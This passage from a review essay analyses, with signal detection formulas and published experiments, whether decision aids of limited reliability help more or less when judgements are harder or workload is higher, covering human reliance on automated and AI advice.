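The same happens if load makes the person defer more often, as Wickens and Dixon expect. With $p$ at 0.5, break-even rises to 71% and the aid again lowers performance by half a point. The aid is still less accurate than the person, so each extra deferral does harm on average. Greater dependence under load can therefore remove the aid's benefit, even though the dependence may look like a sign that the aid is useful.

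The example also assumes that load lowers unaided accuracy by 18 points. In the simulation with unmanned aircraft, it fell by only eight points. If it fell by eight points in the example, $h$ would be 0.85, and performance on the other tasks would have to improve by 5.5 points for a 70% aid to break even.

### When the aid finds the same cases hard

The main objection is that these comparisons hold the aid's reliability fixed. A blurred X-ray or an unusual set of symptoms can mislead a program as well as a person. If $r$ falls along with $h$, the aid may no longer reach even the lower break-even point.

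Wickens and Colcombe describe such a case in aviation. They studied a cockpit traffic display that predicts further ahead than existing emergency collision warnings do. Aircraft paths are less certain further into the future, which makes the alerts considerably less reliable. The pilot has to judge the same uncertain paths, and waiting would make the judgement easier for both the pilot and the display.

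The next table compares two invented aids that are each right 70% of the time overall. Half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the user is right in 93% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard cases. As before, the user defers in 30% of cases and loses one point by attending to the aid.

| Aid | Reliability, easy cases | Reliability, hard cases | Benefit, easy cases | Benefit, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
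| Equally reliable on both | 70% | 70% | −7.9 points | +2 points |
| Less reliable on hard cases | 90% | 50% | −1.9 points | −4 points |

On the hard cases, both aids must be 63% reliable to break even. The first aid exceeds this, but the second falls well short and does more harm on hard cases than on easy ones. Across all cases, each aid lowers the user's accuracy by about three points, so the difference between them would not show up in their overall reliability or overall effect. In general, a harder task makes an aid more useful only if the aid's accuracy falls by less than the user's.

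Many experiments can't test whether a harder task also makes the aid less accurate, because the experimenters decide how often the aid will be wrong. Wickens and Colcombe set their alerts to be right 75% of the time, and Wickens and colleagues fixed the numbers of misses and false alarms in advance. Such an aid doesn't have to work out its answer from the display participants see, so experimenters can make the display harder to read and keep the aid just as accurate. These experiments can give a fair estimate of break-even at each level of difficulty, but they may exaggerate how much more useful a real aid becomes as the task gets harder.

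One condition in Wickens and Colcombe's study was more realistic. Its three-level alert gave an intermediate warning for borderline aircraft, those due to pass at three or four miles, so the alert was least definite where the pilots most needed help.

The strength of the objection should depend on why the judgement is hard. If the information is poor and the aid has only the same information as the user, both are likely to do badly. On such a data-limited task, the aid could beat an attentive user only if it made better use of the information. If the judgement is hard because it requires a long calculation or a search through many items, a computer may still do it well, and $r$ can stay high while $h$ falls.

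The objection is weaker for workload, since giving a pilot a cursor to track doesn't make aircraft paths harder for a computer to predict. Outside the laboratory, however, workload and the difficulty of prediction can rise together. A crowded sky gives the pilot more to do and may also mean the conflict alert has to predict more aircraft paths and course changes.

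## The view that any informative aid can help and underuse is the problem

An aid that does better than guessing carries some information about the right answer, even if it is wrong 40% of the time. Someone who weighs that information correctly should do at least as well with the aid as without it. On this view, aids can help at any reliability above chance. If people do worse with an aid that is right 65% of the time than they do alone, they must be giving it the wrong weight, or attending to it must interfere with their work.

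Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use signal detection theory to argue for the common design rationale that extra information helps if the user weights it optimally, though the benefit may be very small. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, start from probability theory and agree that someone who updates their beliefs correctly can't expect to do worse by seeing an AI's prediction. If so, the main problem with useful aids is likely to be disuse, meaning that people give an aid's advice less weight than its quality warrants.

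The accounting rule gave a different answer because it was based on the assumption that people defer blindly to the aid. Under that assumption, an aid that neither takes up nor frees attention breaks even when it is as accurate as the user. An ideal user, by contrast, follows a weak aid only when their own evidence is even weaker.

### The contingent criterion model

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, which has become the usual account of how people use yes-or-no aids. In this model, the user sees the aid's answer, then examines the case and compares the evidence with a cutoff, as in ordinary signal detection. The user lowers the cutoff after a yes and raises it after a no. A baggage screener might open a bag with a vaguely knife-like shape in it if the aid has flagged the bag, but let the same shape pass if it hasn't.

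This calculation gives the size of the ideal shift. Suppose that signals and non-signals are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally bad, that the aid is right with probability $r$ whether or not there is a signal, and that its errors are unrelated to the user's. Let $x$ be the user's evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that it averages $d'/2$ when there is a signal and $-d'/2$ when there isn't.

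For two bell curves of equal width, evidence $x$ multiplies the odds of a signal by $e^{d'x}$. A yes from the aid multiplies them by $r/(1-r)$. The odds start at even, so after a yes

$$\ln(\text{odds of a signal}) = d'x + \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The user should answer yes whenever this is above zero. That puts the cutoff below the midpoint by a distance

$$k = \frac{\ln\left(r/(1-r)\right)}{d'}$$

and after a no, the same distance above it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement, gives the cutoff in a form that also covers signals that are rare or common.

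An aid that guesses has $r$ = 0.5, which makes $k$ zero, so the ideal user ignores it. Below 50%, $k$ is negative and the user should lean toward the opposite answer, since an aid that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. Because the formula divides by $d'$, people with better evidence of their own should move their cutoff less. For a 70% aid, the logarithm is 0.85, so someone with a $d'$ of 3 should shift by 0.28 standard deviations and someone with a $d'$ of 0.5 by 1.69.

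### What a 70% aid is worth to an ideal user

With these cutoffs, the user's accuracy is

$$A = r\,\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} + k\right) + (1-r)\,\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - k\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The first term covers the cases in which the aid is right, and the second those in which it is wrong.

For the user with a $d'$ of 3, this is about 0.7 × 0.963 + 0.3 × 0.888, or 94.0%, compared with 93.3% alone. For the user with a $d'$ of 0.5, it is 0.7 × 0.974 + 0.3 × 0.074, or 70.4%, compared with 59.9% alone. The table adds a user who is as sensitive as the aid. Its last column is for an aid of the same sensitivity that reports the strength of its evidence along with a yes or no.

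| User's d′ | Alone | With a 70% yes-or-no aid | With a graded aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| 1.05 | 70.0% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 70.4% | 71.9% |

The strong user gains because the aid affects only borderline cases. In 1,000 cases, it changes about 34 of this user's answers, 21 for the better and 13 for the worse. The weak user follows the aid almost everywhere, overruling it in about 40 cases per 1,000. They are right in 22 of those, so their skill adds only about four correct answers to what they would get by always following the aid.

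Difficulty therefore changes how much the aid helps, from 0.7 points to 10.5, even though neither user has a reliability threshold that the aid must pass. The smaller gain would be hard to detect in an experiment. With a 60% aid, the strong user would gain about 0.2 points, or two more correct answers in 1,000 cases. Finding no significant benefit from such an aid wouldn't show that its reliability is below some threshold.

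The figures in the last column come from a simpler formula. If the user's evidence and the aid's are independent, and the user weights each in proportion to its sensitivity, the best combined sensitivity is

$$d'_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{d_h'^2 + d_a'^2}$$

where $d'_h$ is the human's sensitivity and $d'_a$ the aid's. The result can't be lower than $d'_h$, however poor the aid is.

A yes-or-no answer loses some of the aid's information. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best combined sensitivity for many pairs of user and yes-or-no aid, and found that subtracting $0.3\,d'_h d'_a$ under the square root reproduces the results closely. Two detectors with a $d'$ of 1 reach about 1.3 together, compared with 1.41 if the aid's evidence is graded. But the approximation is unsafe for finding a break-even point, because it gives a combined sensitivity lower than the user's own whenever the aid's sensitivity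 is below 0.3 times the user's. For a user with a $d'$ of 3, it would imply that an aid must be at least 67% reliable to help. The exact formula has no break-even point, so this figure is an artefact of the approximation, even though it resembles the thresholds from the pooled experiments.

### Where a threshold above chance could come from

Real users may not adjust their cutoffs to the aid they have. Suppose someone always shifts by the same distance $k$, whatever the aid's reliability. Each time the aid is right, the shift raises their chance of a correct answer by some amount $G$. Each time it is wrong, the shift lowers that chance by $L$. The two balance when $rG = (1-r)L$, so

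$$r^* = \frac{L}{G + L}$$

For anyone who does better than chance, $L$ is larger than $G$ because they have more correct answers to lose than errors to fix, so their break-even point is above 50%.

The next table gives break-even reliability for four kinds of user. The last user weights the aid perfectly but loses a tenth of their own sensitivity by attending to it.

| How the user treats the aid | Easy judgement (d′ = 3) | Hard judgement (d′ = 0.5) |
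|---|---|---|
| Ideal weight, no cost | 50% | 50% |
| Always as if it were 70% reliable | 60% | 58% |
| Always as if it were 95% reliable | 80% | 60% |
| Ideal weight, a tenth of d′ lost | 79% | 55% |

In the signal detection account, a harder judgement doesn't change the break-even reliability for an ideal user, but it can lower it by 20 points or more for a user who trusts every aid too much or whose own judgement suffers from consulting it. The account is therefore consistent with the view that difficulty lowers break-even, but only for these users.

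In this model, giving an aid too little weight can't produce a threshold, because someone who moves the cutoff in the right direction but not far enough still gains something. Giving it too much weight can, but the strong user would have to treat a 70% aid as if it were right 85% of the time to lose the whole benefit. Overtrusting that aid couldn't harm the weak user, since even always following it would raise their accuracy from 60% to 70%. Meyer and Kuchar also find that undertrusting a poor aid leaves people close to their unaided performance, whereas overtrusting it can take them well below.

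Lehner and colleagues show that selective use of an aid can help a good deal even when considering its advice has a drawback. In their example, a user who is right 60% of the time alone accepts 90% of the aid's good advice and 10% of its bad advice. An aid that is right in just 55% of cases, and so is less accurate than the user, still raises the user's accuracy to 68%. But being this selective takes an unusual ability to spot the aid's mistakes.

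### How people used a 93% aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to the ideal. Participants sorted images of random blue and orange dots, presented as samples of a fictional mineral, by dominant colour. In an orange image, each dot had a 52% chance of being orange. After practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the 93% reliable aid, whose answer appeared before the image. The instructions stated the aid's reliability, and participants saw after every trial whether they had been right.

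The analysis included 108 people across three experiments. The aid named a colour in all three, and in the first and third it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In the third, participants won or lost five points on each trial.

The aid raised participants' average accuracy from about 84% to 90% and their $d'$ by 0.54. But they would have been right 93% of the time if they had followed the aid on every image.

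Bartlett and McCarley calculated what each participant's aided $d'$ would have been under seven models of how two sources can be combined. The table shows how far each prediction exceeded the observed value, averaged over the three experiments.

| Model | How it settles the answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the graded evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.00 |
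| Uniform weighting | Averages the graded evidence with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts the cutoff by the ideal distance | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers no only if user and aid both do | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Follows whichever of the two is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers with a probability equal to the aid's reliability | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

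Participants did better than coin flipping and about as well as probability matching, the two least efficient models. The strength ratings made no clear difference. The gain in $d'$ was 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings, and 0.55 in the one without. Participants seem to have ignored the ratings, perhaps to avoid having to remember them.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the shortfall seen with coloured dots in a security task. Better displays may not be enough to fix it, since Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing the format of the aid's cues didn't change how much people depended on it. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference summary, people combine their judgement with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs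 of people combine theirs, so limits on human calculation are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These results are strong evidence that people underuse a very good aid. They provide little evidence about the break-even reliability, because an aid that is right 93% of the time is far above any plausible threshold for people who are right 84% of the time on their own.

### Sluggish cutoffs

Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to their data and found that participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The average cutoff was 0.54 below the midpoint after one answer from the aid and 0.60 above it after the other, while the ideal was 1.19 each way. Psychologists call this insufficient shift "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the likelihood ratio at the cutoff. Researchers found it long ago in tasks without aids,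 where people also shift too little when signals become rarer or errors have worse consequences.

Shifts half the ideal size probably don't explain the whole shortfall. For someone who is right 84% of the time alone, the accuracy formula gives about 95% with the ideal shift and 93% with a shift of 0.6, but participants averaged 90%. Cutoffs that differ between people or vary from trial to trial could explain some of the remaining gap.

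Another possibility is that people sometimes simply defer to the aid. A model in which each participant deferred at a fixed rate when they disagreed with the aid fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data as well as the sluggish-cutoff model did. However, it required those rates to be spread evenly across participants, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought this implausible, so they favoured the cutoff account. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later compared both accounts with a mixture model, in which people choose randomly between the two strategies on each trial. The mixture model fitted best.

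The break-even point depends on which account is right. A person who only shifts their cutoff, and not too far, gains from any aid that is better than chance. A person who defers blindly on some trials gains on those trials only if the aid is more accurate than they are. If people do both, their break-even point should lie between chance and their own accuracy, and it should fall as the judgement gets harder.

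Sluggishness can also lead people to rely too much on poor aids. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments on a simulated production task in which people gave useful warnings too little weight but kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. They conclude that people tend to underweight valid aids and overweight worthless ones. Users who adjust too little to an aid's quality would behave this way, which puts them near the second row of the break-even table, with a threshold around 60%. Underuse is therefore a poor description of how people treat aids near the break-even point, although it fits how they treat reliable ones.

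People may fall further short of the ideal cutoff shift when judgements are harder, because the ideal shift grows as $d'$ falls. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, people judged images without an aid while one answer was more common than the other. Their cutoffs were further from the ideal when the images had lower contrast. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with diagnostic aids. Harder judgements may therefore increase an aid's potential benefit more than they increase the benefit people get.

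### Shared errors, unknown reliability and divided attention

The argument that an informative aid can't lower accuracy depends on the user knowing how the aid's errors relate to their own. The formulas above cover the simplest case, in which the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the aid adds less. For two graded detectors that are each right 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the best joint accuracy from 77% to 73%. This is one reason Lehner and colleagues doubt that aids should imitate human experts.

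A user who knows about the correlation still won't do worse on average with the aid. The danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a tumour, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that triples the odds, raising the chance to 25%. If an AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, the chance is still 25%. A doctor who treats the flag as new evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 50%.

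Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists, yet on average it didn't improve their diagnoses. They did better with the AI when its estimates were confident and worse when its estimates were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues show that a user whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from it, so that mistake alone can't explain the harm. In the model that best fit the data, radiologists both gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own. This study of experts doing a realistic task is the best evidence against the idea that underuse is the only problem.

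High workload seems more likely to limit what people know about an aid's reliability than to make their errors correlate with the aid's. The extra mistakes a busy person makes, such as missing something while looking away, are ones the aid is unlikely to share. Participants in the dot experiments learned the aid's reliability from the instructions and got feedback on every trial. A pilot or a nurse often has to learn it by checking the aid against other information, and someone with several tasks has less time to check.

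The model gives the user the same $d'$ with the aid as without it, which assumes that attending to the aid takes no attention away from the user's own task. This is the assumption that fails most directly under workload. Meyer and Kuchar leave workload out of their calculations, but they acknowledge that an aid could add to it, or that an aid with low sensitivity could still be worth having because it saves effort.

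Losing sensitivity by consulting an aid matters more for people who do well alone. The strong user's gain from a 70% aid disappears if consulting it lowers their $d'$ from 3 to 2.88, a loss of 4%. If a second task has already reduced this user's unaided accuracy to 75% (a $d'$ of 1.35), the same aid adds 3.8 percentage points, and that gain disappears only if consulting the aid lowers their remaining sensitivity by nearly a quarter. Signal detection theory doesn't predict whether a higher workload makes the loss from consulting the aid that large.

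Workload also affects which aid is best. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model an operator and an automated monitor that watch partly correlated sources of information. They show that adjusting the monitor's cutoff to the operator's workload can make the two together perform much better than they do with the usual cutoff, which is set to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the monitor alone. A monitor that is less reliable by itself can therefore be the better choice for a particular operator.

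## Whether a weak aid helps more when the judgement is hard

A harder judgement leaves more errors for an aid to correct, so an ideal user should gain more from the same aid. The table shows the possible gain for an ideal user who is right 84% of the time without the aid (a d′ of 2) and for one who is right 69% of the time (a d′ of 1). The gains come from the signal detection formula for ideal cutoffs.

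| Reliability of the aid | Possible gain, easier judgement | Possible gain, harder judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 85% | 6.5 points | 16.4 points |
| 96% | 12.5 points | 26.9 points |

In every row, the possible gain is more than twice as large when the judgement is harder, but for the 60% aid the increase is less than one percentage point, which is very hard to detect. Suppose 100 people each judge 100 cases with the aid and 100 without it, at both levels of difficulty. From chance alone, their average gain would have a standard error of about 0.5 points on the easier judgement and 0.65 on the harder one. Even if everyone used the aid ideally, the experiment would need about seven times as many trials to have a good chance of showing that the 60% aid helps more when the judgement is hard.

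### Possible gains and actual gains

In an experiment reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020), an aid that was right 60% of the time did not measurably improve people's performance, while aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time did. If these participants were about as accurate alone as those in the earlier coloured-dot experiments, who were right 84% of the time, an ideal user would have gained only half a percentage point from the 60% aid. In that case, we should expect no measurable gain even from people who use a weak aid well.

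Participants came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the better ones. This is partly because even someone who ignores a weak aid completely falls only that half point short of the ideal. But the result also limits how much harm the weak aid can have done. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone and defers blindly to a 60% aid in a fifth of cases loses about five points, which is hard to reconcile with near-ideal performance. Benefit therefore seems to level off around zero as an aid gets worse, at least in this simple task with nothing else to do. If so, the exact break-even point is hard to locate.

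That experiment varied only the aid, but Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the judgement, in a signal detection task with 127 participants. Each person worked both with and without an aid, while the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability varied from person to person. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people don't sufficiently increase how much they depend on an aid when it gets better or the task gets harder.

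People can fall further short of the possible gain on a harder judgement and still benefit more from the aid. Suppose people with an 85% aid obtain 60% of the possible gain on the easier judgement in the table and only 50% on the harder one. Their accuracy rises by 3.9 points on the easier judgement and 8.2 on the harder. To find out whether difficulty moves the break-even point, we need to know the gain itself, measured with aids weak enough to do harm.

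Recent data on chatbots suggest that, as with the 60% aid, better use of a weak model's advice would make little difference. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, estimates that people in the ChatBench dataset gave AI information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting their trust would add about 2.6 points of accuracy for those using GPT-4o, but almost nothing for those using the weaker and much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

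### Two strategies and their break-even points

Whether difficulty should change the break-even point depends on how people use the aid. Tikhomirov and colleagues varied difficulty to find out which strategy people follow. Their participants used numerical readings to judge whether a signal was present. The judgement was easier for one group because the average readings with and without a signal were further apart.

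The mixture of cutoff shifts and outright deferral that best fitted their data affects the break-even reliability fairly strongly. Suppose someone defers to the aid on a fifth of trials, and on the rest shifts their cutoff in the right direction but only half as far as they should. They break even with an aid that is about 75% reliable if they are right 84% of the time alone, and with one that is between 62% and 63% reliable if they are right 69% of the time alone.

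The deferral rate here is invented, and the size of the shift depends on it. How often people defer may itself change with difficulty.

### Sorting circles and ellipses

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they gave the same people a good aid, a useless aid and no aid, on both easy and hard shapes. The useless aid was right 50% of the time, so it could affect performance only by distracting or misleading people.

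Each of the three sessions in the first experiment had 400 trials. People had two seconds to answer and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The aid appeared as an avatar above the shape, with a different avatar for each level of reliability. The next table compares the 82% aid with the other two conditions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Hard shapes | Easy shapes |
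|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 82% aid minus no aid | +1 point (−0.4 to 3) | −0.7 points (−2 to 0.9) |
| Accuracy, 82% aid minus 50% aid | +2 points (0.05 to 3) | −0.3 points |
| Response time, 82% aid minus no aid | −1 ms (−32 to 30) | +15 ms (−16 to 45) |

The interaction between difficulty and type of aid was significant for both accuracy and response time, in the direction Zhang and colleagues expected. But no accuracy difference was larger than two points, and the comparisons with unaided performance are all compatible with no effect. By subtraction, accuracy with the 50% aid was about one point lower than unaided accuracy on hard shapes and less than half a point lower on easy ones. A straight line through the two aids' effects on hard shapes would cross zero at about 66% reliability, a familiar figure, but the effects are far too uncertain for it to mean much. For easy shapes, both effects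 are slightly negative, so the line does not cross zero between the two aids' reliability levels.

The aid that was right 82% of the time made so little difference because people didn't change many answers. Across both aids, accuracy was eight points higher after correct advice than after wrong advice on hard shapes, and four points higher on easy ones. Going from a 50% aid to an 82% aid replaces wrong advice with correct advice on about a third of trials. If advice had the same effect from either aid, that would raise accuracy by less than three points on hard shapes and about one point on easy ones.

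Zhang and colleagues also left four of the 36 participants out of the analysis because they were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. They took this as a sign that the four weren't engaged in the task. But someone who depends heavily on the aid would also score this way, and could gain a lot from it if their own judgement was poor. Dropping these participants may have made the aid look less useful on hard shapes than it was.

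### The capacity coefficient

Accuracy alone can hide a cost in time, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated a capacity coefficient. It compares the speed of aided and unaided responses over the whole range of response times, which shows differences that an average can miss. Let $F(t)$ be the share of responses that people have made by time $t$. The coefficient is

$$C(t) = \frac{\ln F_{\text{unaided}}(t)}{\ln F_{\text{aided}}(t)}$$

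Both logarithms are negative, and they get closer to zero as more responses come in. Suppose people have given 60% of their unaided responses within 600 milliseconds. If they have given 70% of their aided responses by then, the coefficient is −0.51/−0.36, or about 1.4. If they have given only 50%, it is about 0.74.

A coefficient of 1, which researchers call unlimited capacity, means that people respond as fast with the aid as without it. Below 1 (limited capacity), processing the aid slows them down. Above 1 (super capacity), they respond faster with it. The coefficient doesn't directly measure accuracy, and someone could speed up by copying bad advice.

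In the first experiment, capacity was close to unlimited in most conditions, except when an aid gave wrong advice about easy shapes, which slowed people down whichever aid it came from. Overall, people handled the aids slightly more efficiently on hard shapes than on easy ones (d = 0.20). Both results fit the idea that an aid gets in the way more when the user hardly needs it. However, people were slower with the 50% aid than with no aid, even though it barely affected their accuracy.

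The second experiment used the same shapes, but the 82% aid, the 50% aid and unaided trials now came in random order. Capacity was limited whenever the advice was wrong, and difficulty no longer had a detectable effect on capacity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to keep track of which avatar was reliable, so they checked each piece of advice instead of forming an expectation about each aid. This seems plausible, because people can settle on a way of using an aid that stays the same for an hour, but in a mixed sequence they have to recognise the avatar and remember its record each time.

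Zhang and colleagues write that reliability had no significant effect on accuracy in the second experiment, but their own analysis shows that it did. People were clearly more accurate with the 82% aid than without it on hard shapes (d = 0.63), but there was no clear difference on easy shapes. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment gave that a good aid helps more when the judgement is hard. One possible reason is that the second analysis kept all 36 participants, including any who depended heavily on the aid.

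In both experiments, the weak aid, which was right only half the time, didn't make people more accurate, however hard the shapes were. We would expect this of an aid that only guesses, so one that was right 60% or 70% of the time would have been a more useful test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used few stimuli and a narrow range of difficulty. People saw the same four shapes hundreds of times with feedback, so the hard ones may have become fairly easy by the end.

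### When a 50% aid is far better than guessing

An aid that is right half the time can still be very informative if there are more than two possible answers. One example is a cue that points to where a target may be among many distractors. Suppose one of $N$ items is the target, and a person checks them one at a time until they find it. Without a cue, they check $(N+1)/2$ items on average. With a cue of reliability $r$, they check the cued item first and then, if it is wrong, search the rest in random order. The average number of checks becomes

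$$1 + (1 - r)\frac{N}{2}$$

The next table applies this to a 50% cue and gives the reliability at which the cue saves no checks, which is $1/N$.

| Distractors | Checks without a cue | Checks with a 50% cue | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3.75 | 9% |
| 20 | 11 | 6.25 | 5% |
| 30 | 16 | 8.75 | 3% |

With 30 distractors, the cue saves more than three times as many checks as with 10, and its break-even reliability falls from 9% to 3%. In this case, a harder task makes a weak aid more useful and easier to justify. A wrong location cue also does little harm, since the person wastes only one check. Wrong yes-or-no advice can lead directly to a wrong action, and if both answers are equally likely to be right, advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than a guess. Pooling aids by percentage reliability can therefore be misleading, because 50% is good for a location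 cue but useless for such yes-or-no advice.

A visual search study by St. John and Manes (2002) may be a real example of a weak aid helping in this way. The aid ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale. Bartlett and McCarley report that people did better with these graded cues than with yes-or-no cues. A ranking can shorten a search even when its first choice is wrong, because the target may be at the second or third location it suggests. But this result compares two kinds of aid rather than an aid with no aid, so it is not good evidence about break-even.

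### Near and distant tanks

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to measuring a shift in break-even. With no time limit, 140 participants clicked on every tank they could find in still pictures of grassland. They searched nine scenes unaided, then nine with each of six aids that placed an icon over supposed tanks. The aids were right 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% of the time. Their errors were all misses (tanks without an icon) for roughly half the participants and all false alarms (houses with a tank icon) for the others.

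Aids that missed tanks never made people less likely to find them than they were unaided. This makes sense, because at 0% reliability such an aid would show no icons, and the scene would look the same as it does without an aid. But when the aid gave false alarms, even a fairly small number of marked houses made people miss more tanks than they did unaided, although every real tank was marked too. These participants also spent less time on each scene as false alarms became more common, while participants whose aid missed tanks searched for longer.

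Distant tanks were harder to find, and false alarms did more damage when people searched for them. Monfort and colleagues conclude that an aid must be more reliable for distant targets than for near ones. The baseline argument implies the opposite, since people who find fewer tanks on their own should be easier to help.

They attribute this to the difficulty of checking a mark on something far away. A user who can see that a nearby object is a house will reject the wrong icon above it, but at 700 metres the icon may be more convincing than the object. Suppose that on near targets a user is right 90% of the time alone, accepts half of the aid's corrections, and gives up a right answer for wrong advice only 2% of the time. If the user's errors and the aid's are independent, the aid breaks even at a reliability of about 26%. On distant targets, the user is right 70% of the time alone and still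 accepts half of the corrections, but gives up a right answer for wrong advice 30% of the time. The break-even reliability rises to 58%, even though the user's unaided accuracy is 20 points lower. Difficulty can therefore raise the break-even reliability if it harms people's judgement of the aid more than it lowers their unaided accuracy.

The analysis may have produced some or all of this shift. Monfort and colleagues estimated unaided performance with a model that had no term for distance, so they apparently compared aided performance on near and distant targets with the same unaided average. Suppose that people working alone miss 10% of near tanks and 30% of distant ones, or 20% overall. Suppose also that an aid breaks even at 70% reliability at both distances, and that each extra ten points of reliability lowers the miss rate by five points. Measured against the 20% average, the aid would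 seem to break even at 50% reliability for near tanks and 90% for distant ones.

Estimating a separate baseline for each distance could fix this, since people searched for both near and distant tanks without an aid. Until someone does that, the study is good evidence that the type of error matters, but weak evidence about whether distance raises or lowers the break-even reliability.

Another problem with the false-alarm group is that less reliable aids came with fewer tanks. Each set of nine scenes contained 36 tanks or marked houses in total, so there were 36 tanks at 100% reliability but only nine tanks and 27 marked houses at 25%. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which may have made the poor aids look more harmful than they were. The unaided scenes always came first, so practice could have made all the aids look somewhat better.

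Factors other than distance also seemed to move the threshold. Monfort (2017) set out to test the 70% figure in a dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, and found that the required reliability depended on whether people had to find a vehicle or identify its type. It also differed substantially between outcome measures, with very little consistency among the thresholds, so an aid could be above break-even for speed but below it for accuracy in the same task.

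### The missing baseline in baggage screening

Modern airports can let passengers leave laptops and other electronics in their bags, which saves time but makes it harder for screeners to see a bomb hidden inside a device. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, summarises a study of professional screeners with three explosives detection systems and concludes that a system's benefits depend on both its reliability and how well screeners perform without it. This agrees with the accounting rule. A later experiment varied the difficulty directly.

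In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 certified screeners, two of whom they later excluded. One group saw electronic devices in separate trays without an aid, another saw them in trays with an aid, and a third saw them inside bags with an aid. The aid detected 75% of the bombs and gave false alarms for 9% of the other images. Screeners detected more bombs with the aid when the devices were in trays, but when the devices were in bags, they ignored many of the alarms and missed many of the bombs.

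The experiment shows that screeners with the aid did worse on the hard task, but it doesn't show that the aid helped them less, because nobody searched the packed bags without an aid. If unaided screeners would have found 20% of those bombs and aided screeners found 50%, the aid would have helped a great deal, despite the alarms they ignored.

The aid's reliability is also hard to interpret. The aid was right 90% of the time, but because only 4.2% of the images contained a bomb, an aid that never sounded would have been right 96% of the time. About three quarters of the actual aid's alarms were false. Each screener saw only 16 bombs, 12 of which the aid flagged, so an individual's detection rate is imprecise. Huegli and colleagues advise airports to send every bag that sets off the alarm to a further search, instead of letting the screener dismiss the alarm on screen, and this advice doesn't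 depend on a break-even point.

### How to measure a moved break-even point

There is strong evidence that an aid's possible benefit grows as the judgement gets harder, partly because this follows from the mathematics. There is also reasonable evidence that people get some of this extra benefit from a good aid, as they did on the hard shapes in Zhang and colleagues' second experiment. The evidence for weak aids is much thinner. Location cues are the most promising case, but the argument for them rests mainly on arithmetic. A "weak" location cue is also one that is right half the time among 11 or more possibilities. None of these experiments shows a weak aid going from harmful to helpful as a yes-or-no judgement gets harder.

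Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers note in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* that most studies of AI advice use assistants that outperform people. Such studies can measure how much of a large potential benefit people obtain, but they include few cases near the point where an aid stops helping.

A better test would combine the range of aids in Monfort and colleagues' study with the unaided baseline that Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues have for each level of difficulty. The same people would make an easy and a hard judgement, alone and with aids that were right, say, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The unaided trials would come at different points in the session to balance out practice and fatigue. Signals would be equally common throughout, and each aid would make misses and false alarms in the same proportion, so that only reliability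 and difficulty changed. The analysis would estimate the break-even point at each difficulty and put a confidence interval on the difference because, as with workload, a significant interaction with reliability wouldn't be enough to show that the break-even point had changed.

Such an experiment needn't be very large. In the example based on Tikhomirov and colleagues' mixture, break-even falls from 75% to between 62% and 63%, and near those values each extra percentage point of reliability adds about 0.4 points of accuracy. With 100 people and 100 trials per condition, chance would typically move each break-even estimate by less than two percentage points. Differences between people would add to this error, but a 12-point shift should still be detectable. If people mostly ignore weak aids, however, the benefit will stay close to zero as reliability changes, and even a much larger experiment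 may not find a clear break-even point.

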